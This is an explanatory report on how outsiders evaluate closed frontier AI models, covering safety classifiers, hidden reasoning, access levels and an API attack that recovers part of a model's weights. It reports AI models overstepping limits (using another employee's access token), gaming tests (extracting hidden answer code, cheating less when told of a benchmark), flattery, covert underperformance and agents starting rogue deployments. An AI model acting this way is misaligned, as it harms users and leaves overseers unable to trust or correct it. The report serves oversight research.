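
Anthropic's current classifiers descend from a design that the company published in January 2025. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, trained theirs as follows:

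1. Write a "constitution", a list in ordinary language of what is allowed and what isn't. In the chemical weapons example, explaining school chemistry is allowed and purifying restricted chemicals is not.
2. Have a language model without safety training write requests and replies for every category on the list.
3. Translate and paraphrase these examples to get more variety, and add simulated attacks and plenty of harmless text.
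4. Train one classifier on inputs and another on outputs.

The output classifier gives a new score after every token. If the score passes a threshold, the software stops the reply.

In automated tests using attacks that were not in the classifiers' training data, the model with classifiers refused over 95% of attempts, compared with 14% for the model alone. The classifiers increased the compute needed to run the model by 23.7% and the share of requests refused in real traffic to Anthropic's app by 0.38 percentage points. In a tougher test of an earlier prototype, Sharma and colleagues invited 405 people to seek detailed answers to ten forbidden questions. After an estimated 3,000 hours or more, nobody had got all ten answers. But the prototype refused far more requests than the later version, so this result doesn't show that the later one is equally strong.

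A successor followed in January 2026. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, added a linear probe that reads Claude's own activations as it writes. This makes screening much cheaper. For a published model with 27 billion weights, a probe would need about 377,000 operations per token, while a separate classifier with only four billion weights would need about 8 billion. If the probe's score is high enough, a second model reads both sides of the conversation, and the software combines the two scores:

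final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

If the probe gives 2 and the classifier gives −1, the final score is 1.1 − 0.45 = 0.65, and the software compares this with its threshold. Cunningham and colleagues ran the system in the background for a month on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5. Out of every 10,000 exchanges, the probe sent about 550 to the second stage and the system flagged about 5.

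| Design | Computing cost (original = 100) | Refusals on real traffic | Serious weaknesses found per million attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original: separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 0.073% | 18.7 |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 150 | 0.038% | 8.9 |
| Two stages without a probe | 27.8 | 0.036% | 8.8 |
| Two stages with a probe | 3.5 | 0.050% | 5.1 |

The saving in compute is large and hard to dispute, but the other columns call for more caution. The 5.1 figure comes from a single weakness found in about 198,000 attempts. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports an 87% drop in refusals, from 0.38% to 0.05%, but Cunningham and colleagues put the original design's rate at 0.073%, which would make the drop about a third. Only Anthropic has the traffic needed to judge which comparison is fairer.

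OpenAI also uses two stages. According to Cunningham and colleagues, the first checks only the topic, such as whether a conversation relates to biology.

By June 2026 Anthropic was running a probe on all Fable 5 traffic to look for hacking. It has since changed what its safeguards block, so anyone who had measured Fable 5's refusals in June would have had to measure them again. After Amazon reported a gap in the safeguards, Anthropic trained a new classifier to close it. In August it changed the biology classifier to block far fewer harmless questions, though Anthropic says it still deliberately blocks some content that is very likely benign.

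### Reasoning that users don't see

OpenAI has hidden the raw chain of thought since it released o1, its first reasoning model, in September 2024. ChatGPT users see a model-written summary instead. Anthropic's API also offers summaries, and one of its classifiers blocks prompts that ask Claude to reproduce its internal reasoning in the reply. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* warns that even asking Claude to fill in a box labelled "reasoning" can trigger the classifier. Customers may still ask Claude to explain its answer, but an explanation written afterwards may not match the reasoning that produced the answer.

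A model's raw reasoning can contain things that a user would want to know. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and its sister model Mythos 5 describes a test in which Mythos 5 had to submit code but found the usual tool blocked for security reasons. Mythos 5 came across another employee's access token, wrote in its reasoning that using the token was "ethically questionable", and used it anyway. A summary of the reasoning might have left out that remark, and the finished work might have looked normal.

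Anthropic also reports that Mythos 5's full reasoning is denser and harder to follow than that of earlier models. A user who reads a summary of it therefore relies on a second model's account of a text that is hard to interpret.

### Changes that users noticed first

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI changed the weights of GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, but kept the same name in the app. The updated model began to flatter people and praise bad ideas, and users posted examples on social media. OpenAI edited the system prompt as a temporary fix and then restored the previous version. It later explained that it had added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which had weakened the rewards that limited flattery. Its standard tests and a trial with users had looked good, though some expert testers had felt that the model was slightly off.

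GPT-5's router, not its weights, failed for part of the first day, and users complained about poor answers. The next day, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the fault had made GPT-5 seem much dumber and promised to make it clearer which model was answering. In September 2025 paying customers noticed that a different model was answering some of their emotional messages to GPT-4o. OpenAI then confirmed that it was testing a router for sensitive conversations.

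In August and September 2025, faults in the software that serves Claude made its answers worse. The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop* lists three: the system sent some requests to the wrong servers, put odd characters into some replies, and chose poorer output more often than it should have. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) adds that Anthropic runs Claude on three hardware platforms, which makes such problems harder to manage.

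According to a status notice quoted by Willison (2025), the worst fault lasted from 5 August to 4 September and affected "a small percentage" of requests to Claude Sonnet 4. InfoQ reports that it affected up to 16% in the worst hour. Some users suspected Anthropic of saving money by serving a weaker model at busy times. The company denied this, but outsiders could not test the denial. In the same detailed account, which Willison praised, the company admitted that it had taken too long to notice the faults.

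In the spring of 2026 users complained for about six weeks about Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three changes:

- On 4 March the company lowered the default amount of reasoning from high to medium, to shorten long waits. A message in the product announced this.
- On 26 March it introduced a bug. The software was supposed to delete old reasoning once after an hour's idleness, but it went on deleting it at every turn, so Claude kept forgetting why it had done things.
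- On 16 April it added a line to the system prompt limiting the length of replies. The usual tests had found no problem, but a broader set later showed a 3% drop on one evaluation.

InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) notes that neither the API nor the model's weights were affected. Comparing the weights from February and April would therefore not have revealed the cause of the complaints.

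Users in these cases had good evidence of a problem, but they couldn't tell whether the cause was a new model, a new prompt or a faulty server. Secrecy was only part of the difficulty, because at first Anthropic couldn't reproduce the Claude Code problems either. Many of its staff used a different build of the tool, and an unrelated change hid one of the bugs from them. But Anthropic had a record of every change and could undo them one by one, while its customers had to wait for an explanation and take it on trust.

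### The same weights in different products

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 have identical weights. Anthropic sells Fable 5 to the public with extra classifiers and offers Mythos 5, without some of them, to vetted partners who defend important software. In a test of attacks on the Firefox browser, Mythos 5 produced a working exploit in 88.4% of 250 attempts, compared with 8.8% for the older Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic didn't report a score for Fable 5. Every hacking test triggered Fable 5's classifiers, and flagged requests normally go to Opus 4.8, so Anthropic concluded that the public product is about as good at hacking as Opus 4.8.

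An inspector with only the weights would therefore greatly overestimate what Fable 5's ordinary users can do. A customer who tested only the product would underestimate the model, because she would see hacking at the level of Opus 4.8 and learn little about what could happen if someone stole the weights or a classifier failed. The UK's AI Security Institute got partly past the hacking safeguards within days, though not reliably on long tasks. In another hacking test, the classifiers flagged 407 of 410 runs, but only after 27 turns on average, by which time the stronger model had already done some of the work.

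System prompts make a difference on more ordinary subjects too. Anthropic tested Fable 5 through the API with no system prompt and again with the prompt from its app:

| Fable 5's responses | API, no system prompt | App |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests handled safely | 96.94% | 98.51% |
| Harmless requests refused | 0.01% | 0.49% |

The app is safer but refuses harmless requests far more often, though still fewer than one in 200. Anthropic found that the new model handled some conversations about suicide and self-harm worse than its predecessors, and largely dealt with this by rewriting the app's prompt. A business that builds a counselling service on the API doesn't get that prompt, and has to find and fix the problem itself. Anthropic's later card for Mythos 5.1 also reports that the app's instructions improved how the model handled harmful requests.

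The same request can also produce different results in Anthropic's apps and its API. When a classifier flags a request in the apps, the user gets an answer from an Opus model and a notice saying so. If the user has turned this switching off, the conversation pauses instead. The API returns a refusal by default, usually naming the category, such as hacking or biology. Customers can choose automatic switching instead, and later messages in that conversation may then go straight to the weaker model for about an hour. Each API response includes the name of the model that answered, so a careful tester can separate the two models' results.

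Anthropic ran its main tests of whether Mythos 5 misbehaves on the bare model. When it ran a smaller set of misuse tests on Fable 5 with safeguards on, more than half of the conversations switched to Opus 4.8 at some point. The main results describe the weights well, but people who use Fable 5 for sensitive subjects get responses from a mixture of two models. Anthropic also cautions that it updates prompts and classifiers on a different schedule from models, so its results for Fable 5 only describe early June 2026.

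To reconstruct how a product behaved on a particular day, an inspector would need the weights and that day's prompts, classifiers, thresholds, routing rules and settings. The inspector would also need proof that the company was serving a model with those weights.

### Why developers keep these layers secret

People trying to defeat a safety classifier would study any description of it. Sharma and colleagues say they left out some details for security, which is reasonable. But they published the full constitutions, and Cunningham and colleagues gave the formula for combining the scores. Evidently a developer can tell people which subjects a classifier covers and how often it makes mistakes without telling them how to defeat it.

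Competition is the other common reason for hiding chains of thought. A rival could train its own model on them, and OpenAI cited competitive advantage when it hid those of o1. OpenAI also said that it wanted to monitor the model's reasoning, so it could not train the model to make that reasoning presentable, and that the unpolished text was unsuitable for users. This is a good argument for leaving the reasoning alone during training. It also supports hiding the reasoning from the general public, but it applies much less to outside evaluators who have signed a contract.

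The reasons for secrecy are weaker for system prompts. Anthropic and xAI have published at least some of theirs without going out of business. In February 2025, Grok's visible reasoning helped expose an instruction in its system prompt that xAI said it had never approved.

Anthropic went furthest with Fable 5. In the first published version of the system card, it said that the model would deliberately give weaker help with building frontier AI models and that users would not be told. Willison (2026) quotes the methods listed in the card: altering the prompt, steering the activations, or adding a small set of fine-tuned weights. The first two do not change the model's weights. Anthropic wanted to avoid speeding up rivals that might lack comparable safeguards, and it expected to affect about 0.03% of traffic.

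*Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reported that researchers were furious. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, called the policy "secret sabotage" and said it supported the view that AI safety is an excuse for monopoly. Jeremy Howard of the research group Fast AI objected that Anthropic would keep using its best model for its own AI research while hindering everyone else's. Others worried that if Fable 5 did badly on an AI research task, academics testing it would not know whether the model was incapable or had been covertly limited.

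Outsiders would have struggled to find these limits themselves. If the affected requests were spread evenly, someone who sent 1,000 prompts would have had a 26% chance of hitting at least one. They would then have had to recognise a weakened answer without seeing the full-strength one. Anthropic had written in April, in its account of the Claude Code problems, that it never intentionally degrades its models.

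Willison also reported that, within two days of the release, Anthropic apologised and made the limits visible. Fable 5 now openly passes such requests to an Opus model. Anthropic warned that a larger number of harmless requests might trigger the new limits while it refined the classifiers. Critics learned of the original plan only because Anthropic had disclosed it on page 13 of a 319-page document.

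## What developers publish and what the public interface reveals

Someone with no contract, court order or copy of the weights can still learn about a closed model in two ways. They can read what its developer publishes, and they can open an account and question the model.

### System cards and safety frameworks

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) covers harmful requests, medical advice, invented facts, deception and attempts to get round the model's safeguards. It also includes sections on tests by the UK's AI Security Institute and Apollo Research, a group that looks for deceptive behaviour in AI models. The discussion of whether people can monitor the model's reasoning runs from page 43 to page 70, but the section on data and training starts on page 6 and ends by page 7.

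Developers do report bad news in their system cards. In its card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned behaviour from very low to low, because incidents during hacking tests had made the company less certain. But readers can't tell what a developer has left out or check findings that rest on the model's internals.

Several developers also publish a safety framework, which sets out the dangerous abilities they will test for and what they will do if a model has them. Outsiders can then notice when a company changes its commitments. For the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), seven experts graded nine companies, and Anthropic got the best grade for its framework, a B−. The index also reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause unilaterally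 if their models came close to certain dangers. Some frameworks lack numerical thresholds, which makes it hard for outsiders to show that a company has broken its promise.

### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

Since 2023, academics have compared how much AI companies disclose. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company discloses how much computing power the final training run used and whether it publishes a default system prompt. Two researchers scored each indicator separately and agreed 89.4% of the time. The companies could then object or disclose more, which raised their scores by almost ten points on average.

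The average final score was about 41 out of 100. IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history, followed by Writer (72) and AI21 Labs (66). All three sell mainly to businesses. xAI and the image company Midjourney tied for last with 14. Among the best-known closed developers, Anthropic scored 46, Google 41 and OpenAI 35.

| Share of indicators met | Average of 13 companies | Anthropic | Google | OpenAI |
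|---|---|---|---|---|
| Properties of the training data | 15% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| How much and how people use the model | 25% | 60% | 0% | 20% |
| Computing power, energy and emissions | 26% | 0% | 11% | 0% |
| Who uses the model and to what effect | 29% | 29% | 29% | 14% |
| Risks | 32% | 60% | 20% | 60% |
| Release of the model | 69% | 75% | 88% | 63% |
| Protections for businesses that build on the model | 75% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

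Wan and colleagues suggest that copyright lawsuits discourage companies from describing their training data, and that companies see computing power as a competitive advantage. IBM met every indicator in both areas, so disclosure is possible. But IBM says one of its Granite models cost about $10 million, and a company that spends so little on a model probably has fewer secrets worth protecting than a frontier developer.

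The 2025 average is hard to compare with the averages of 37 in 2023 and 58 in 2024, because only 9 of the 100 indicators stayed the same, many of the others became stricter, and the set of companies changed. Some of the apparent sharp decline since 2024 is real, though. AI21 Labs disclosed its training compute and energy use in 2024 and no longer does, and only 7 companies agreed to submit reports, half as many as the year before. The 2025 edition assessed models that were current in May of that year, such as Claude 4 and OpenAI's o3, so it doesn't cover what companies disclose about their models now.

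A developer can publish its weights and still score poorly on transparency. DeepSeek and Alibaba let anyone download their models, but Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) gives them scores of 32 and 26.

The index also shows that outsiders could reproduce little of a typical system card. Twelve of the 13 companies published results on what their models can do, but only AI21 Labs and IBM released the code and prompts needed to repeat those tests. Only IBM did so for risk tests. No company adequately disclosed how much of its test material also appeared in its training data, so readers can't tell how much of a high score reflects memorization rather than ability.

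### What companies say about outside testing

The Future of Life Institute also sent the nine companies a survey. Alibaba, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral did not respond, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta said they had commissioned outside tests before releasing their leading models, and Z.ai said it had not. No company reported giving an outside tester access to weights or activations.

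According to these answers, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have the final say over what appears in their own cards. OpenAI lets evaluators publish freely about tests they run on a released model, but they need its approval to publish results from before the release. It also shows evaluators its summaries in advance so that they can correct factual errors, which offers some protection against misleading summaries but none against omissions. Google DeepMind acknowledged making "very minor" changes to Gemini 3.1 Pro between testing and release without mentioning them in the model card.

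### What repeated questions can establish

People who don't trust the documents can test the model themselves. This works well for common behaviour. If a model refuses 970 of 1,000 randomly chosen harmful requests, its true refusal rate for such requests is probably between 96% and 98%. Testers can also look for bias by changing one detail at a time. Suppose a tester submits 1,000 job applications under a man's name and the same 1,000 under a woman's, and the model recommends 62% of the first set and 54% of the second. Only the names differ, and the 8-percentage-point gap is too large to put down to chance.

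Tests of ability give stronger evidence when a model succeeds than when it fails. Solving a difficult problem shows that the model can do it, provided the answer wasn't in its training data, but a model that fails may need a better prompt or more time, or may be deliberately underperforming.

Repeated questions can reveal what in a prompt triggers a behaviour, as Karvonen and colleagues showed by renaming a function's parameters, but not what happens in the model between the prompt and the reply. The woman's application might do worse because of a crude association with her name or because of a longer chain of reasoning about her career, and these faults could need different fixes.

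Outside testers can easily miss rare behaviour. If a model does something dangerous in one conversation out of 100,000, a tester who holds 1,000 conversations has a 1% chance of seeing it. She would need about 300,000 to have a 95% chance. A company that serves 100 million conversations a day would record the same behaviour about 1,000 times daily, so its logs are a far better place to look. A tester can improve her odds if she correctly guesses what triggers the behaviour.

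Safety classifiers can also make it harder for outsiders to test a model. According to DeepLearning.AI's *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, independent testers of Claude Fable 5 had to decide whether to measure the model alone or the product with its refusals and substitutions. When the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis ran its index, the older Opus 4.8 handled roughly 8% of the tasks instead. Independent testers could not assess Mythos 5, which was restricted.

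### Models that recognise tests

All these methods assume that a model behaves the same way in a test as it does elsewhere, which is risky if the model can tell the difference. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) showed 12 models 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from real use. They asked each model up to five questions about a transcript, such as whether it came from a benchmark or a live product, and scored the transcript by the share of answers that pointed to a test.

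They then calculated how often a randomly chosen test would score higher than a randomly chosen real conversation. Guessing would give 0.5, and perfect recognition would give 1. The results ranged from 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6. Among the closed developers' models, the newest in each family did best.

Li and colleagues treat these figures as an upper limit, because a model that can spot a test when asked may not consider the question otherwise. They also had to assume that the models answered honestly. Every model tended to judge transcripts written by Claude as more like real use, so a score depends partly on the source of the examples. But the method needs only an API, so any outsider can repeat it on a new model.

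A model's recognition that it is being tested matters only if it changes behaviour, and outsiders have less evidence about that. Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 mentioned significantly more often than earlier models that it was being tested, but that this had only modest effects on its behaviour. For Mythos 5.2, the company's investigators used interpretability tools to look for signs that the model had recognised a test and let this influence a choice. They found such signs in 43% of transcripts from automated audits, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1, according to *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026). As cheema objects, the system card gives little or no idea whether these choices made the model look better or worse, or by how much. Readers therefore can't correct the card's other results for the effect.

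One outsider has used prompts alone to measure how telling a model that it is being tested changes its behaviour. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) used a task designed to tempt models into cheating. Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of attempts, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a sentence saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour. The same sentence barely affected Fable 5.1, which went from 57% to 53%. The experiment took a couple of days and used a single task, and peralice calls it very tentative.

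If the effect is real, it also casts doubt on good results. On a wider set of such tasks, Fable 5.2 cheated about 10% of the time and the next-best model, Opus 5.5, about 30%. Fable 5.2 may be more honest, or it may be better at noticing traps. When peralice gave it an ordinary programming task that happened to have exploitable flaws, it cheated. With only an API, a tester can tell a model that it is being tested but can't reliably convince it that it isn't. Anthropic came closer to doing this with Claude Sonnet 4.5 by steering its activations.

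### Weights recovered through an API

Outsiders once managed to extract actual weights from closed models by asking the right questions. Carlini, Paleka and colleagues did this in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024) by exploiting the last step of the computation, in which a block of weights, W, turns the final vector into token scores:

scores = W × final vector

Suppose the final vector has only two entries and the vocabulary has four tokens. Each reply then produces four scores, but they are always a mixture of the same two columns of W. Once a tester has two independent sets of scores, she can write every further set as a combination of them. Real models work the same way on a larger scale. Carlini and colleagues collected thousands of sets of scores and counted how many were independent to find the length of the model's final vector. They also recovered W from the same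 data, up to an unknown change of coordinates.

OpenAI's API showed probabilities for only the few most likely tokens, but it also let customers raise any token's score. The researchers raised different tokens into that top group, then subtracted the amount they had added to work out the original scores. For under $20, they recovered W for two small OpenAI models, ada and babbage, and learned that their vectors had 1,024 and 2,048 entries. They also found the vector length of GPT-3.5 Turbo and estimated that recovering all of its W would cost less than $2,000.

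This was one block of weights out of many, and nobody could have run the models with it. The researchers warned the companies before publishing. OpenAI and Google then changed their APIs, and OpenAI stopped customers from combining the two features in the way the attack required. These changes protected the weights but also limited honest testers, who can use token probabilities to see how close a model came to giving a different answer.

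Preventing distillation gives developers a further reason to withhold token probabilities, which, like written reasoning, are good training material for a rival. For the same reason, developers watch for accounts that send huge numbers of varied prompts, which an auditor looking for rare behaviour would also have to do.

### Terms of service and safe harbours

A researcher can read most websites without permission, but to study a closed model she needs an account, which the company can restrict or close, as the Federation of American Scientists points out. She also has to accept terms of service that may forbid her research. To test whether a model will help with a crime, for example, she has to ask it to, and the company's software may not distinguish her from a criminal.

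*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre and others, 2024) examined the policies of seven leading developers and found that none fully protected independent research. Stanford HAI adds, in an article on the paper, that companies often obstruct such research through their terms or by suspending people who report flaws. The paper proposed two commitments. Under a legal safe harbour, a company would promise not to sue researchers who act in good faith and follow rules for disclosing what they find. Under a technical safe harbour, it would also promise not to close their accounts for doing this research. Researchers need the second commitment as well as the first because they can't finish a study without access to the model.

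Security researchers already have something similar. In 2022 the US Justice Department said it would no longer prosecute good-faith security research under the main federal hacking law. But its policy doesn't necessarily cover someone who studies, say, whether a chatbot encourages self-harm, since that doesn't involve breaking into anything. In January 2026 the bug-reporting company HackerOne introduced a safe harbour written for AI research (SiliconANGLE, 2026). Companies that voluntarily adopt it promise not to take legal action over good-faith research and to support researchers if a third party does, according to CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research*.

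CyberScoop found that OpenAI and Anthropic generally keep tighter control. OpenAI selects a network of outside testers and assigns their projects. Anthropic's disclosure policy covers people whose sole purpose is to find a reportable vulnerability, and asks them to notify the company before they publish. Anthropic says it supports their right to publish and only wants to coordinate the timing. Coordination is reasonable for a security hole that criminals could exploit, but a study of political bias may not qualify for the policy because it has no vulnerability to report.

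In March 2026 OpenAI (2026) began offering rewards for reports of abuse and safety risks that don't count as security flaws. Meta's reward programme also covers catastrophic risks, according to the Future of Life Institute. These rewards encourage researchers to report problems to the company, but they don't protect researchers who want to publish. Wan and colleagues' index has an indicator for whether a company discloses its policy on suing good-faith researchers. IBM met it, while Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI met none of the indicators on monitoring a model after release, including this one.

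## Levels of access for outside evaluators and the reasons for limits

Some developers agree to give evaluators more access than a public account provides, by letting them test a model before release or read unpublished material. What the evaluators can learn depends on the terms of the agreement, and specialists have proposed several overlapping ways to classify these agreements.

### What each kind of access allows

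Casper and colleagues took the terms "black-box", "grey-box" and "white-box" from software testing and added two more. With "de facto white-box" access, an evaluator can run any experiment on a model, including calculating gradients and fine-tuning it, but can't copy the weights. "Outside-the-box" access covers what surrounds the model, such as training data, source code and the company's own test results. An evaluator can have it with any of the other kinds of access or not at all, so someone with the complete weights might know nothing about how the company tested the model.

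Two papers from January 2026 build on this scheme. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) defines three levels, each specifying what kind of model access evaluators get, how much information they receive and how long they have. Black-box access comes with basic information, grey-box access with more, and white-box access with nearly everything. Evaluators have at least 20 working days at the lower two levels and longer at the top one.

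| Access | What the evaluator can do | What it can establish | What the developer risks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Send prompts and read replies, sometimes with raw reasoning or with safety filters off | That the model can do something dangerous, if a prompt brings it out | Misuse of an unfiltered model |
| Grey-box | Also see some internal information, such as token probabilities or classifier scores | More precise results from fewer samples, and some weaknesses that prompts miss | Clues to the model's design, and leaked methods for defeating its safeguards |
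| De facto white-box | Run any experiment on the developer's servers | Hidden abilities and behaviours that no prompt brought out | Reverse engineering, though the weights stay put |
| White-box | Do all this with a copy of the weights | The same, without relying on the developer's servers | Theft of the whole model |
| Outside-the-box | Read data, code and internal results | Whether the company tested properly, and where a fault came from | Trade secrets reaching rivals, and security details reaching attackers |

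The labels differ slightly in meaning between papers. Casper and colleagues include fine-tuning only in white-box or de facto white-box access, while Charnock and colleagues include a basic form of it in grey-box access. Charnock and colleagues also count seeing a model's raw chain of thought as black-box access, although ordinary customers rarely see it. An evaluator who reports "grey-box access" therefore needs to list what that included.

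In the other January paper, Brundage and colleagues rank audits by how much confidence they justify. For limited assurance, an auditor tests one system through its API for a few weeks and accepts most of the company's statements on trust. The auditor might conclude that three weeks of testing produced no evidence that the system can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. For moderate assurance, auditors spend months reading internal documents, interviewing staff and repeating some of the company's tests. They could catch a company that reported only its best results, but probably not one that hid an entire training run.

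High assurance requires white-box access over several years and the authority to examine anything. At the top level, auditors assume the company may be trying to cheat. They make unannounced inspections and use records that nobody can alter undetected. Brundage and colleagues think such audits might one day verify an agreement between the United States and China. They very roughly estimate the cost at $300,000 to $600,000 for limited assurance, $1 million or more for moderate assurance and several million dollars a year for the top two levels. They recommend limited assurance for all frontier AI and, as a near-term goal, moderate assurance for the leading companies.

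### What evaluators have received

METR has tested models in partnership with their developers since 2023, when it worked on GPT-4 and an early Claude, according to METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*. It had only a short time to test OpenAI's o3, and published its results on 16 April 2025. The same document also lists three evaluations of DeepSeek and Qwen models in 2025, which METR could do without involving the companies because the weights were public.

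Charnock and colleagues report that outside evaluators had a week or less with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025. They argue that one to three weeks is enough time for evaluators to find obvious weaknesses, but usually not enough to design new tests or repeat those that went wrong. As of January 2026, they knew of no frontier developer that had given evaluators more than 20 working days.

METR had fuller access to GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. OpenAI provided the final checkpoint, the raw chain of thought and a "railfree" version, presumably one without the usual safety restrictions, all through an API. METR (2026) tried to estimate the model's time horizon, which is the length of software task that the model completes half the time, measured by how long the task would take a person. But the model often cheated. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The estimate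 was about 11 hours if METR counted cheating as failure and more than 270 hours if METR counted it as success.

METR did not consider either figure robust. It still judged that the model was not far ahead of its rivals, partly because of other test scores OpenAI had shared. Even with the right checkpoint and the model's full reasoning, METR depended on OpenAI's own measurements for an important conclusion.

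Earlier in the year, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a broader exercise for METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), published in May. They gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including raw chains of thought, and to non-public information about how they used and monitored AI. METR wanted to know whether AI agents inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without any human's knowledge or permission. It concluded that the agents could plausibly start a small one, but could not make it very hard to stop. Nobody could have investigated this with a public account, because the answer depends on models and monitoring systems that only the companies' staff use.

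METR wrote a private report for each company, and each company decided which of its non-public facts METR could publish. The companies could also remove or anonymise details, and METR mentioned this only where it thought the missing material was highly relevant to its conclusions. The companies had no right to approve the public report as a whole, but METR sent them a draft a week before publication as a courtesy. METR says this arrangement gave it more editorial independence than earlier evaluations had allowed.

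Evaluators have also read documents that the public can't see. METR (2026) reviewed an unredacted copy of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. Brundage and colleagues count METR's review of an earlier Anthropic sabotage report among the first audits to reach the lowest level of assurance they define.

These arrangements gave evaluators better information and less restricted models, but apparently didn't let them see the computation inside those models. Charnock and colleagues knew of no white-box pilot by outside evaluators on a closed model. METR's summary of what the four companies provided doesn't mention activations or gradients, and all the model access it describes is black-box by Charnock and colleagues' definitions.

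### Why developers set limits

Stolen weights, like published ones, are beyond the developer's control. Brundage and colleagues report that thieves have already taken research secrets from at least two frontier AI companies. If evaluators had their own copies of the weights, each evaluator would be another target for theft.

METR's experience shows that attackers target evaluators. METR (2026) disclosed that in March 2026 someone stole a key it used for a developer's public models and spent about $600,000 in credits over three weeks. A researcher had put the key on a personal server running a hastily built app, and a fault in the app had silently disabled its login check. METR was slow to notice the theft, partly because its own tests often use huge amounts of computing and produce odd errors.

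In May, hackers who may have wanted access to frontier models probed METR's systems and tried to trick its staff into revealing passwords. Around the same time, METR accidentally left a database open to anyone who could find and exploit a bug. The database included some output from sensitive models that should not have been there. METR believes the attackers did not see it.

These incidents are a good reason not to send weights to a small organisation, but they don't justify refusing to let evaluators study activations on the developer's own servers. Some danger remains even when the weights stay there. If the stolen key had given access to a model without safeguards, the thief could have used it to plan attacks.

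Protecting trade secrets is another reason for limits. Token probabilities can reveal details of a model's design, as Carlini and colleagues showed by recovering part of a model. An evaluator who works with several companies might also accidentally pass one company's methods to another. This risk applies especially to documents about training data, which could help a rival even if nobody leaked the model.

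Developers also worry about misuse by evaluators. To find out what a model could do for a criminal, evaluators may need a version that never refuses, and their notes on getting past the safeguards would be useful to criminals. OpenAI says in *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) that it normally gives evaluators models intended for release and offers deeper access only when a test requires it.

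Testing also takes staff time, because someone has to set up secure access, answer questions and supervise visitors. This work often comes just before a release, when the engineers who know the model best are busy. A longer test may delay the release, or the developer may keep changing the model, so that the evaluators test a different version from the one customers get. Charnock and colleagues suggest standard procedures and a staff member to coordinate each evaluation. This would reduce negotiation somewhat, but a company would still have to choose between delaying its release and cutting the test short.

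### Protecting a model while outsiders study it

The most direct way to protect the weights is to keep them on the developer's servers and let evaluators run experiments through an interface. This is de facto white-box access, and the National Deep Inference Fabric already offers something like it for published models. A developer that keeps its weights private would also have to limit what the interface returns, since someone who collected enough activations and gradients might be able to reconstruct parts of the model.

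A more elaborate version uses a secure enclave, a protected area of a computer chip that lets an evaluator test a model without receiving it or revealing the test questions to the developer. According to Brundage and colleagues, Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute have tried this with software from the non-profit OpenMined, but only on small systems that were not in commercial use. Charnock and colleagues think such tools still need to become more efficient and easier to operate.

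Evaluators have tried working on site at frontier developers, which makes it easier to share sensitive logs and documents. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) covers six days at OpenAI after the Hugging Face attack. The visit was planned for two days, but OpenAI invited the investigators back twice when the first data proved too limited. Before that, a METR employee spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its own agents and found several new weaknesses, according to METR.

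Evaluators can also reassure developers by controlling what each member of their staff can see. METR (2026) checks the backgrounds of people it hires and rehearses awkward questions with them. When a developer provides an unreleased model, METR gives it a codename such as "playful-panda", and only the researchers assigned to that evaluation can use it or read its output. In March, someone stole a researcher's key but got no access to sensitive models, because the researcher had none. This separation failed in May, when sensitive output ended up in the wrong database.

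Evaluators have used on-site work and vetted staff to study frontier models, while enclaves have had only a small trial. Of these remedies, an interface for running white-box experiments on a closed frontier model would give the most access to the model's internals, but it apparently remains a proposal.

### Who chooses the evaluator

Even excellent access usually depends on the developer choosing to give it. The developer picks the evaluator, agrees on the scope, sets the date, and can refuse access next time. It might choose an evaluator for being competent or for being easy to work with, and outsiders can rarely tell which.

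OpenAI has published excerpts from the contracts that let it approve findings from evaluations done before a model's release. An unreleased model's outputs and the contract's terms are confidential unless OpenAI permits their disclosure. OpenAI says it reviews reports to protect secrets and correct errors. Those are reasonable purposes, but the contract's wording would also let OpenAI block a conclusion it disliked.

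In its report on GPT-5.6 Sol, METR says it had an informal understanding that OpenAI would check only for confidential material, and that it didn't change any conclusions as a result of the review. METR could freely publish anything based only on public information, but OpenAI had the legal right to stop it from publishing conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information. METR therefore warned readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight".

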